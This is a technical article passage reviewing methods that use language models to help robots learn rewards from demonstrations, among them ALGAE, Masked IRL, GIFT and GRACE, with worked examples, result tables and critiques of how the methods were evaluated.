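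### What ALGAE achieved on a robot arm

Peng and colleagues tested the loop on their simulated arm, with one relevant feature missing from the list each time. They moved the goal after training, let the robot choose a trajectory, and scored it with the true reward, scaled from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | IRL on the raw recording | Random choice |
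|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Mug orientation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The laptop result is the most convincing, and it held up when the researchers moved the laptop instead of the goal (0.93 for ALGAE, against 0.54 and 0.61 for the two prompting methods). The other results are weaker. For height above the table, the standard errors of 0.12 and 0.16 are almost as large as the gap of 0.17. For distance to the person, ALGAE did no better than asking the model for the whole reward. Each figure comes from only five test scenes and three random seeds.

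IRL on the raw recording did about as well as choosing at random, so these few demonstrations were nearly useless without some prior about what matters. More surprisingly, when the model listed all the features at once, setting the weights from demonstrations did not clearly beat letting the model guess them. Peng and colleagues found that the prompting methods produced many irrelevant features. With a cluttered list, IRL can give weight to coincidences, such as an apple that happened to be far from the mug in every demonstration. So besides separating the naming of features from the weighing of them, a method has to keep the list short, which is the purpose of ALGAE's comparisons.

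ALGAE's lead was wider on a real four-legged robot than in simulation because clutter made a bigger difference. The robot had to approach a watering can, water a plant and carry a wet rag past a textbook. When the model wrote the whole reward, it included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene.

Chen and colleagues object that ALGAE's tests began with all but one or two of the true features already on the list. The results show that the loop can find a missing feature, which is easier than building a list from nothing. Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only where the language model's prior matches the behaviour the person wants. If someone steers around a laptop because the varnish on that part of the table is still wet, the model will probably propose distance to the laptop as the feature, and IRL will find a weight that fits. If somebody then moves the laptop,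 the robot will drag the mug through the wet varnish.

### Deciding when the list is complete

In ALGAE's experiments, the loop stopped when the robot's trajectory was close enough to the demonstration, as measured by the true features, including those the program was still looking for. A deployed system would not have access to the true features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is doing what they want.

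ELEMENTAL has a substitute that needs no hidden answers. Its language model sees images of a demonstration and drafts a set of features, and IRL fits the weights. The system then adds up each drafted feature over the robot's behaviour and over the demonstration, and returns both lists of totals to the model, which revises the features. In a simulated task in which a four-legged "ant" learns to run, performance fell from 8.49 to 5.05 without this revision. In a cabinet-opening task it fell from 0.36 to 0. (These are the best of three runs, so a typical run would do worse.)

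But comparing totals of the drafted features cannot show that a feature is missing. If the demonstration and the robot both have a path length of 7 and a total distance from the laptop of 40, the comparison shows a perfect match even if the robot is holding the mug at 45 degrees. I would sooner trust having a person watch the robot in a few new scenes, or checking against demonstrations held back from training. Adding a feature should make the held-back demonstrations more probable if the feature is useful, and usually won't if it is irrelevant.

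Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model used the demonstration. They showed it images of random behaviour, such as a humanoid falling over, while IRL still learned from the good demonstrations. Performance on cabinet opening fell from 0.36 to 0, but the ant only dropped to 7.13, and a pole-balancing task improved from 233.92 to 269.46. For the simpler tasks, the model evidently got most of what it needed from the written task description and the simulator's code. Features derived from those sources may be good, but they don't come from interpreting what this demonstrator meant.

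*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also starts from generated features, but learns their weights from choices between pairs of imagined trajectories instead of from demonstrations. Each pair differs in at most two features, which should make the choice easier. A person or another language model can make the choices. If a language model makes them, no evidence from the person is used in either generating the features or learning their weights.

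### Masked IRL: marking what to ignore

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, train a single neural network to score situations for many different preferences, with an instruction telling it which preference applies. They pair every demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The instruction may be vague, so a language model interprets it before training:

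1. **Clarify the instruction.** GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and a reference trajectory, here the shortest path between the same start and end points. If the person says only "Stay away" and the mug keeps further from the laptop than the shortest path does, the model should return "Stay away from the laptop".
2. **Produce a relevance mask.** GPT-4o receives the clarified instruction and a list of the 19 numbers that describe the scene: 12 for the position and rotation of the robot's hand, and 7 for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. It marks each number 1 if the reward should respond to it and 0 if not.
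3. **Train the reward.** The network learns from the demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL, and pays a penalty whenever a number marked 0 affects its score.

The shortest path is a reasonable reference if people go straight unless they have a reason not to. Unlike ALGAE's reference, it does not change during training, so a preference that the shortest path already satisfies stays hidden.

The prompts also contain much of the designers' own judgement. One example in the clarification prompt describes a mug that travels high above the table and directly over the laptop. The model should answer "Stay away from the table", because avoiding something as bulky as a table means staying high above it, whereas avoiding a laptop means keeping to one side of it. This reasoning is sensible, but it is a part of the generalization prior that the designers wrote by hand. Someone who moves the system to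 a kitchen would need to rewrite it.

A mask can only select from numbers the robot already records. None of the 19 indicates whether the mug holds liquid, so no mask could express "keep liquids away from electronics". ALGAE can define new features, but only ones it can compute from the recording. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports that the team plans to add cameras, which would let the robot pick out objects around it. Amin and colleagues use GIFT for a separate problem, extending a reward to an unfamiliar object.

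### The masking loss on a three-part state

The penalty in step 3 is

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here s is a state, meaning the numbers that describe one moment of the demonstration, and ℓ is the instruction. The network's score for the state under that instruction is r(s | ℓ), and mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is a copy of s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to number j. The factor (1 − mⱼ) is zero for relevant numbers, so only changes caused by irrelevant ones count. Training minimises

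L_IRL + λ · L_mask

where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and λ sets how much the mask counts.

Take a simplified state with three parts: the mug's distance from the laptop (0.5), its distance from the person (0.8) and its height above the table (0.2). The instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", so the mask is (1, 0, 0). Suppose the half-trained network scores a state as

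r = 2 × laptop distance + 1 × person distance − 0.5 × height

which gives 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. Now add 0.4 to each part in turn:

| Part changed | Mask | New score | Change in score | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance, 0.5 → 0.9 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Person distance, 0.8 → 1.2 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Height, 0.2 → 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The loss for this state is 0.6, or 6 after multiplying by a λ of 10. Training can reduce it by moving the weights of 1 and −0.5 towards zero. The weight of 2 on laptop distance adds nothing to this loss, so the demonstrations alone determine that weight.

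### How well Masked IRL worked

In simulation, each of five features (the mug's orientation and the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face) could have a weight of +1, −1 or 0. This gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the one where every weight is 0. Hwang and colleagues trained on 40 of these preferences, fine-tuned on 30 others, and tested in scenes with new object positions. They measured the win rate, which is how often the learned reward is higher for the better of two trajectories.

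A network trained with the masking loss matched or beat one that received the instruction but no mask. The network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same win rate, which matters because demonstrations are slow to collect. But all the relevant features had weights of the same magnitude, so the simulation hardly tested whether demonstrations can determine trade-offs, such as how much extra height is worth a little more distance from the laptop.

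They tested vague instructions on six simpler preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close"), and others gave only the object ("Table"). The following table shows how well the masks picked out the relevant numbers. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask kept, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

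| Instruction given to the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by the model | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Clarification closed about half of the gap in F1 between vague and clear instructions. According to the paper's caption, clarification improved every measure, but recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882. With a vague instruction, the model marks too much as relevant, which does limited harm. Clarification narrows the mask to one interpretation, and if that interpretation is wrong, the mask is more likely to leave out something that matters.

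The clarified instructions were correct 76.4% of the time on average. Guessing would be right a third of the time when the instruction didn't say which of three objects it meant, and half the time when it left out "close" or "away", so the model learned something from the demonstrations. But two choices in the experiment made the results better than we should expect from a deployed system.

An answer counted as correct if *any* of the model's suggestions was right. The prompt allowed one or two suggestions, and the average was 1.12, so about 12% of answers contained two. Each preference involved only one object, so at least one suggestion in each pair was wrong, and any wrong suggestion still went into the training data as another instruction for the same demonstration. If we count only answers with a single, correct suggestion, the accuracy could be as low as 64.4%.

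Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round, which they could identify because they knew the true preferences. A deployed system would not have those preferences to check against, so it would have to use an ordinary round. With the best round, Masked IRL had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the network trained on vague instructions without a mask. An ordinary round would probably do less well, though the paper does not report how much less.

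Two experts guided a real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best available trajectory and the one chosen using the learned reward. Masked IRL's average regret was 59.4% and 44.8% lower than that of the methods it was compared with. But the robot chose from a fixed set of test trajectories. A planner that can generate its own paths has many more chances to find one that the learned reward scores too highly.

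### Why soft masks survived errors that hard masks did not

Hwang and colleagues also tried a hard mask, which sets every number marked 0 to zero before the input reaches the network. Hard masks also beat the network without a mask when the masks were perfect. They performed poorly when the masks came from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft masking loss kept most of its advantage.

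If the model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, a hard mask replaces the position with a zero in the network's input, so more demonstrations cannot correct the mistake. A soft mask leaves the position in the input and penalizes the network for responding to it, so the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty.

Whether they win depends on λ. The random noise averages 0.5, so in the three-part example a weight w on a masked part adds a penalty of about λ × 0.5 × |w| per state. If each unit of weight on laptop distance improves the fit to the demonstrations by 3, then training keeps the weight when λ is 1, because the penalty is only 0.5 per unit. When λ is 10, the penalty is 5 per unit, so training drives the weight to zero and the soft mask does the same damage as a hard one. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

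Their network is not a weighted sum, so these numbers do not apply to it directly. It also had some protection that the example lacks, because it learned from many preferences at once. If a mask dropped the laptop for one demonstration, the network could still learn from others to respond to it. This helps when the language model makes occasional mistakes, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. According to the project page for *Masked IRL*, the trained network works out what is relevant from a new instruction by itself, so it does not depend on a new mask being correct.

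### Letting the data decide how far to trust the model

A mask of ones and zeros treats a confident judgement and a near-guess alike. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a graded version, in which a language model estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. The system then pulls the feature's weight w towards zero with a penalty of ½λⱼw², where λⱼ is proportional to that estimate. With λⱼ = 10 and demonstrations that improve the fit by 3 per unit of weight, the best weight is 3/10 = 0.3. If more demonstrations double the improvement to 6, the weight rises to 0.6. Evidence against the language model's judgement therefore has some effect from the start, whereas under the absolute-value penalty in the masking loss it must first cross a threshold.

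In simulations by Merker and colleagues, pulling the weights of supposedly irrelevant features towards zero improved on a standard method. Also discarding what the demonstrations appeared to show about features the person had neglected, and asking the person about those features instead, produced a larger gain. They caution that the method assumes the features have been sorted correctly, so sorting mistakes carry through to the reward.

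A softer penalty can still increase prediction error if the relevance ratings are inaccurate, as Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) showed in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, in a controlled test outside robotics. They simulated prediction problems in which only 20 of 1,000 features mattered. They gave each feature a relevance rating from 1 to 5, as a language model might, and varied the quality of the ratings from random to perfect. One existing method, LLM-Lasso, penalises the weights of low-rated features more heavily. With mediocre ratings, its error was up to 1.64 times that of the same method without ratings. In one such setting, it never selected a relevant feature with a rating of 1, and it wrongly selected 35.6% of the irrelevant features with a rating of 5.

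As a safeguard, LLM-Lasso uses held-out data to choose how heavily to rely on the ratings, and should stop using them if they do not help. Skinner and colleagues suggest that mediocre ratings are good enough to pass this check when they should fail it. Choosing λ for a relevance mask by performance on a few held-out demonstrations could fail in the same way.

Their alternative learns how far to trust the ratings along with everything else. It makes the prior probability that a feature matters proportional to its rating raised to a power η. If η is 1, a feature rated 5 starts out five times as likely to matter as one rated 1. If η is 2, it is 25 times as likely, and if η is 0, the ratings have no effect. The method gives η = 0 a prior probability of one half, so the ratings gain influence only if they agree with the data. With random ratings, its error stayed within 0.1 of the error without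 ratings, which was around 30 in the harder setting. With good ratings, the error fell to about a quarter of what it was without them. Nobody appears to have tried this on rewards learned from demonstrations, but it would suit a builder who cannot tell in advance how good the interpreter's masks are.

The recordings provide another check on a mask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the fact that features vary little between demonstrations when a person controls them carefully, and widely when the person neglects them. If ten demonstrated paths with different starts and goals all pass about 30 centimetres from the laptop, a mask that marks the laptop as irrelevant is probably wrong. The comparison should include the shortest paths for the same starts and goals, because the scene itself can keep a feature constant. If the shortest paths pass anywhere from 0 to 60 centimetres from the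 laptop, the demonstrator is keeping the distance near 30.

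## Extending a learned reward to new situations

Features and masks determine which recorded quantities a reward depends on, but not how a robot should treat an object that appeared in none of the recordings, such as modelling clay it encounters after learning to pack a paintbrush.

Amin and colleagues built GIFT for this case. GIFT keeps the learned reward as it is and changes the description of the new scene, so that the clay counts as a paintbrush if it plays the same role. A language model chooses this replacement, called a state mapping, from its own reading of the demonstrations, so the model alone determines how the robot treats new objects.

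### Three calls to a language model

GIFT calls a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) three times:

1. **Infer the intent.** The model receives the person's trajectories beside reference trajectories for the same scenes, such as shortest paths. Both arrive as text, for example as lists of how close two objects were at each moment, from 0 (far apart, or one of them missing) to 1. The model returns three possible motivations, most likely first, with the features that go with each. It must name categories instead of particular objects, so "sharp objects near fruit" and not "scalpels near peaches".
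2. **Name the property that groups the objects.** From the motivations, the model derives short yes-or-no questions such as "is this a fruit?" and sorts the training objects under them.
3. **Map each new object.** The model receives the motivations, the questions, and the names of the familiar and the new objects. It matches every new object to a familiar one with the same role, or labels it "distractor", which means that it is irrelevant to the person's aim.

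The paper writes the model's judgement as a similarity K(s, s′ | ω) between a familiar state s and a new state s′, given the reading ω (omega). It runs from 0 to 1. The mapping f picks the most similar familiar state:

f(s′) = the familiar state s with the highest K(s, s′ | ω)

The robot then scores a new trajectory τ′ by

R̃(τ′ | ω) = R(f(τ′))

R is the reward IRL learned from the demonstrations, and it stays fixed. At each moment of the trajectory, the mapping swaps the identities of the objects and keeps everything else, such as the position of the arm. In the version Amin and colleagues tested, K is 1 (same role) or 0 (distractor).

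The formula contains one reading, but the third prompt includes all three. If the readings disagree about an object, a builder can't tell from the mapping which one determined how it was mapped. A builder who wants to trace a bad mapping to its cause should include only one reading in each prompt.

### From "art supplies" to "painting supplies"

Suppose the person packs a paintbrush and leaves the snacks on the table. IRL gives a weight of 3 to the paintbrush being in the bag and −1 to a snack being in the bag. The next scene has clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The reward has no feature for any of these, so packing any of them scores 0, and the robot has no reason to prefer one.

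Under the reading "pack art supplies", the language model maps the clay to the paintbrush and labels the other two objects distractors. Packing the clay now scores 3, and packing either of the others still scores 0. But suppose the model had written "set aside painting supplies" instead:

| New object | Mapping under "pack art supplies" | Score if packed | Mapping under "set aside painting supplies" | Score if packed |
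|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling clay | Paintbrush | 3 | Distractor | 0 |
| Sketchbook | Paintbrush | 3 | Distractor | 0 |
| Watercolours | Paintbrush | 3 | Paintbrush | 3 |
| Easel | Paintbrush | 3 | Paintbrush | 3 |
| Toothbrush | Distractor | 0 | Distractor | 0 |
| Dish scrubber | Distractor | 0 | Distractor | 0 |

Both halves of the table show the same demonstration and the same learned reward. A person who packs a paintbrush and leaves the snacks could have meant either description, so whether the clay and the sketchbook get packed depends only on which wording is chosen.

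Even a correct mapping is crude, because the clay inherits the paintbrush's full reward weight when the person may care only half as much about the clay. Similarly, if the robot learned to keep a mug 30 centimetres from a laptop, it will keep the mug the same distance from a phone that maps to the laptop. The prompt also lets several new objects map to the same familiar one. If a phone and a camera on a desk both map to the laptop, a builder must decide what "distance to the laptop" means. Using the distance to the nearer object is probably safest.

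### Results in simulation

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one, the person wants to keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects, and in another, to sweep paper items away from a spill. In the other two, the person packs a backpack with art supplies or reading material, and fills a drawer with valuables or electronics. According to the abstract, the tests covered over 50 unseen objects, but the description of the experiments has over 50 objects in total, divided between training and testing.

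The evaluation used win rate, counting a tie as half a win, averaged over 250 pairs of trajectories per scene and three random seeds. It compared GIFT with mapping objects by appearance, mapping them by the similarity of their descriptions, and using the same language model without an interpretation of what the demonstrator meant. The first two methods need a cut-off below which an object counts as a distractor. Each was also run with the cut-off that worked best on the test answers, which would not be available to a deployed system.

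GIFT had the highest win rate on every task, beating the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. In the backpack scenes, even the best cut-off could not fix the other methods' errors, because a toothbrush and a broomstick scored as more similar to a paintbrush than clay and a tablet with a stylus did. Any cut-off low enough to include the clay would also include the toothbrush. GIFT's errors were also low on sets that people could group in more than one way, such as a metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver, which might be art supplies or metal things.

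These conditions favoured the language model. The preferences came from reward functions that the researchers wrote, not from people, and each preference has a short, familiar name such as "art supplies" or "valuables". Somebody who packs whatever their teacher asked for last week has a preference with no such name, but the model would probably still give it one.

The researchers also ran the mapping ten times for each reading and kept the most frequent answer. This removes random slips in the mapping, but it can't correct a misreading, because all ten runs use the same reading.

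### Whether the sentence itself helps

Without an interpretation of the demonstrations, the language model mostly erred by labelling relevant objects as distractors. This is unsurprising because its prompt named the objects but didn't describe what the person did with them. The comparison shows that evidence about the person helps, but not whether it helps to put that evidence into a sentence, because a model could also receive the demonstrations and map the objects directly.

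An earlier system supplies the missing comparison. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, gave a language model a few examples of where someone keeps things, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. The model summed them up in a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet), then used only the rule to decide where new objects go. They tested this on 96 scenarios:

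| What the model worked from | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense, without examples | 45.6% |
| The examples alone | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Having the language model, a variant of GPT-3, state the rule first cut the error rate from 21.5% to 8.8%. About 70% of the remaining errors disappeared when a person wrote the summary instead, so most of them came from mistakes in the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues connect the gain to the finding that models answer better after writing out intermediate steps. Many current models write out these steps without being told to, so a separate summary may improve accuracy less today.

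Chat assistants show a similar weakness in inferring what people want. In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had ten models infer a simulated user's preference from eight earlier conversations. On average, less than half of what any model inferred was correct. The models were much better at acting on a preference than at inferring it. When given the true preference, they satisfied it well, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rising from 7.16 to 9.63 out of 10.

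### The real robot

Amin and colleagues repeated the backpack and drawer tasks with a real arm and objects it had not seen in training. GIFT inferred its readings from trajectories of the real arm. Each method then scored four trajectories, one for each object the arm could pick up. The project page by Amin and colleagues lists what each method chose:

| Method | Pack art supplies | Store valuables |
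|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Modelling clay | iPhone |
| Similar appearance | Dish scrubber | Paper ring |
| Similar description | Toothbrush | Digital clock |
| Language model without a reading | Salt shaker | Hand sanitizer |

Each competing method chose a different wrong object, so the scenes seem to contain one decoy for each method. The scenes illustrate the failures well, but they don't show how often such failures would happen in an ordinary room.

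The clay's lead under GIFT also looks modest. Amin and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities with the exponential rule and plotted them on an axis marked only up to 0.4. Picking at random among four objects would give each a probability of 0.25. If the clay's probability was 0.4 and the others shared the rest equally, its trajectory scored only about 0.7 higher than theirs (e^0.7 is about 2, and 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4). A robot that always takes the best trajectory would still pack the clay, but a small error elsewhere in the reward could change its choice.

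In a further demonstration, the person's aim changed but the setting stayed similar. When the aim was to pack reading material, GIFT packed a notebook and ignored an art supply. When the aim was to store electronics, it stored a headset and ignored a valuable bracelet.

GIFT's experiments supplied the names of the objects, which the paper lists as a limitation because a camera system makes mistakes. TidyBot's results give an idea of how many to expect. Its cameras located 92.5% of the objects on the floor, and it recognised the category of 95.5% of those. It handled 96.2% of the recognised objects successfully, so 85.0% of all the objects ended up in the right place. The language model chose the right place every time once the category was known.

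### How broad the reading should be

The first limitation Amin and colleagues name is that a language model may vary unpredictably in how abstractly it interprets a demonstration. Putting a paintbrush in a bag could mean "pack this paintbrush", "pack painting supplies", "pack art supplies" or "pack things for school". The robot would leave the clay behind if the interpretation were too narrow and pack a lunchbox if it were too broad.

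TidyBot's summaries were sometimes too specific and sometimes too general. The most common error was listing the objects in the examples, which is useless for new objects. Other summaries merged places that the person kept apart, turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers".

People have a way of choosing the breadth. If someone lists Austin, Dallas and Houston, most listeners think of cities in Texas and not of cities in the United States, although both fit. It would be a suspicious coincidence for three American cities picked at random all to be in Texas. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, use a standard formula for this, called the size principle:

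P(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

Here X is a set of n examples, h is a category that contains them all, and |h| is the number of things in the category. If an example lies outside the category, the probability is zero.

Suppose a person is packing items from a house that contains 40 art supplies, 10 of them for painting. They are four times as likely to pack a particular paintbrush if they mean "painting supplies" (1/10) as if they mean "art supplies" (1/40). If both readings were equally plausible at the start, the paintbrush raises the probability of "painting supplies" to 0.8. After three painting items the ratio is 4³ = 64, and the probability is about 0.98. If the person then packs a sketchbook, the probability of "painting supplies" falls to zero because a sketchbook is not for painting.

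The principle assumes that the person picks examples at random from the category they have in mind. If brushes are the only art supplies on the table, packing three of them reveals no more about the category than packing one. Robot demonstrations often violate this assumption because someone other than the demonstrator chose what to put on the table.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether language models narrow their guesses in the same way. They told five models that a computer program had produced certain numbers, such as 16, 32 and 2, and asked whether the program would also produce another given number. They did the same with cities. When asked directly, most of the models did not shift towards the smallest category that fit as they saw more examples. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the number questions, while people answered yes to 24%. GPT-4o, the model behind GIFT, narrowed its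 guesses slightly after three or four examples.

GPT-4o had the necessary knowledge, since it could almost always tell whether a number was even, a square or a power of two. When the prompt listed such properties for every number, its answers came close to people's. GIFT's second call looks similar because it names the properties that objects share, but by then the model has already settled on three motivations. It would probably help to have the model list categories from narrow to broad before comparing them with the demonstrations.

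*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025), a later study of the same number game, found that people generalized from even one example, while the models needed more. The models also relied more on mathematical rules, while people switched flexibly between rules and similarity.

Models can also mix levels of generality in their explanations. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) uses invented words so that models cannot rely on world knowledge. In one problem, every dropant is a gomper, two dropants and another gomper are rainy, and the best explanation is that every gomper is rainy. One model's answer also included the redundant claim that every dropant is rainy. This is harmless in a logic puzzle, but in GIFT, "art supplies" and "painting supplies" could both reach the mapping prompt, where they would lead to opposite conclusions about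 the clay.

Other errors may matter more than excessive breadth. Kim and colleagues inspected 50 poor answers from each of two models. Only 2% of the first model's answers and 6% of the second's were too vague. In 10% and 50% respectively, the model had guessed from common sense or the current request instead of using the earlier conversations, and in most of the others it had taken a preference from the wrong context. Common-sense guessing would be hard to notice in GIFT's tests, because there the guess is often right. For example, someone who saw only the words "paintbrush", "canvas" and "backpack" would also say "art supplies".

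A demonstrator can choose examples that count against readings that are too narrow or too broad. Packing a sketchbook with the paintbrush rules out "painting supplies", and leaving a school calculator on the table counts against "things for school". These two choices narrow the range of readings more than packing many brushes would.

### What the prompt rules out

GIFT's first prompt requires exactly three motivations and includes the instruction "BE AS SPECIFIC AS POSSIBLE". It has no option for saying that the intent is unclear, so the model must produce three specific aims even if the person moved things about with no particular aim. The model ranks the three without attaching probabilities, so a near-tie looks the same as a clear winner. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT neither calibrates its confidence nor abstains when it is uncertain.

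The prompt also excludes explanations that are only about movement. The model must explain why the person acts, not how they move, and rewrite any answer that is only about movement, so "take curved paths" could never appear among the readings in the mug example. If someone guides the arm along a curve because it moves more smoothly that way, the model will still produce an explanation about liquids and electronics.

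Under the third prompt, the model should label an object a distractor if it cannot find a strong match, so the robot ignores objects the model is unsure about. That is a sensible default for packing a bag, where the worst result is a missing item, but a dangerous one for carrying coffee. If the model cannot match a hearing aid, the robot does not protect it, whereas if the model mistakes a wooden tray for a laptop, the robot only takes an unnecessary detour. The F1 score that Amin and colleagues report for the mappings does not reflect this difference. A builder who uses GIFT near hazards should reverse the default, so that the robot avoids doubtful objects.

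### A weak check on the readings

Before testing the rewards, Amin and colleagues checked whether the readings were reasonable. They converted each reading and the true intent into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They did this ten times per task. The readings were closer to the true intent than a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects" was.

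Scoring higher than "move objects" is a weak test. If the true intent is "pack art supplies", then "pack painting supplies" would almost certainly pass too, even though it leaves the clay on the table. It would be better to compare against near misses, or to compare the mappings that each reading produces. The paper also describes one of the true intents inconsistently. In the text, the person in the spill task wants to sweep paper items away from the spill, but the chart of similarities labels the same intent "Keep Distance to Electronics".

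### An error bound that measures confidence

The appendix contains a mathematical guarantee, which is meant to show that mapping cannot distort the reward arbitrarily. It assumes that the learned reward for a single state changes by at most L for each unit of dissimilarity, 1 − K. It follows that

|R̃(τ′ | ω) − R(τ′)| ≤ L · Σₜ (1 − K(f(s′ₜ), s′ₜ | ω))

The left side is the difference between GIFT's score for a new trajectory and the score the learned reward would give it without any mapping. The right side adds up, over all moments t, the dissimilarity between the new state and its replacement.

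The left side makes the wrong comparison. Scores computed without the mapping may be arbitrary for new objects, which is the problem GIFT is meant to solve, so staying close to them is no advantage. In the art-supplies example, the mapping's whole benefit is that it raises the score for packing the clay from 0 to 3.

The right side of the bound depends on the reading, because K is the similarity judged under ω. Suppose the person wants only painting supplies, but the model reads "art supplies" and maps the clay to the paintbrush with full confidence. K is then 1 at every moment, so for a trajectory of 20 moments the bound is L × 20 × (1 − 1) = 0, whatever L is.

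Taken literally, the bound would require that 3 ≤ 0. The assumption fails here because K = 1 requires the learned reward to score clay and paintbrush the same before any mapping, which would make GIFT unnecessary. Amin and colleagues say the assumption suits graded similarities, and that the bound only provides some intuition for their yes-or-no version.

The intuition is misleading even for graded similarities. Suppose that L is 1, that GIFT gives packing the clay a score of 3, and that the assumption now holds:

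| Case | Person's true reward for packing the clay | K | Bound | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading, full confidence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Right reading, slight doubt | 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |

The bound grows with the model's uncertainty, whether or not the model is right. A builder who used the bound to decide which mappings to check would check the second mapping and accept the first without checking it.

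A more useful bound starts from the person's true reward, R*. By the triangle inequality,

|R(f(τ′)) − R*(τ′)| ≤ |R(f(τ′)) − R*(f(τ′))| + |R*(f(τ′)) − R*(τ′)|

The first term on the right is the error of the learned reward in familiar scenes, which a builder can estimate from demonstrations held back from training. The second is the difference between what the paintbrush and the clay are worth to the person. In the example with the wrong reading, the first term is 0 if IRL learned the paintbrush's value correctly, and the second is 3. The builder can't estimate the second term from similarities computed under the model's own reading, but can by asking the person to look at a few of the proposed pairs and say whether clay belongs with the paintbrush.

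## Writing the reading as code or rules and scoring it

A language model can write its reading of what the demonstrator meant as a program that computes the reward. People can read the program, and a builder can run it on recorded behaviour to check whether it scores the demonstrator's actions above worse ones. ALGAE's language model also writes code, but only for single features. GIFT uses its language model's reading without testing it against any data.

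### How GRACE finds a reward program

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write many candidate programs and keep the ones that best separate good behaviour from bad:

1. **Collect examples.** Expert trajectories show the task done well. Negative trajectories come from an agent that acts at random.
2. **Write the first programs.** The model reads some expert trajectories and writes Python functions that take a state and return a number.
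3. **Score and rewrite.** The system runs each program on the examples and computes its fitness. The model then receives a program's source code with some states it scored badly, and writes a corrected version. Fitter programs get more rewrites, and only the fittest survive to the next round.
4. **Look for counterexamples.** An agent trains on the best program. Its trajectories join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

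The fitness of a program r is high when it gives expert states high rewards and negative states low ones:

f(r) = average over expert states of log D(s) + average over negative states of log(1 − D(s))

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

D(s) is the estimated probability that state s came from an expert, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent in training would take the recorded action a in that state. Suppose π is 0.5. A program that gives 2 to an expert state and −2 to a negative state has D values of 0.94 and 0.21, and a fitness of about −0.3. A program that gives 0 to both states has a fitness of about −1.5. The highest possible fitness is 0.

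Sapora and colleagues also report a different measure, a "fitness" of 1.0, which means the program scored every expert state above every negative one. "Ranking accuracy" is a clearer name for this measure.

### What GRACE achieved

BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as opening a door. A solver program supplied the demonstrations. With eight demonstrations per task, GRACE's reward programs reached a ranking accuracy of 1.0 on held-out trajectories at all 20 levels. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on these rewards and compared their success rates with those of agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, a method that trains a neural network to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's.

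| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door described by its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Move two balls to the right rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many levels | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

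Agents trained on GRACE's reward can outperform agents trained on the true reward, because the true reward arrives only on success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress. The researchers designed the three levels marked "new" so that they could not have been in the language model's training data. Two of these were too hard even for agents trained on the true reward. On the third, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward, although the program's ranking accuracy was perfect.

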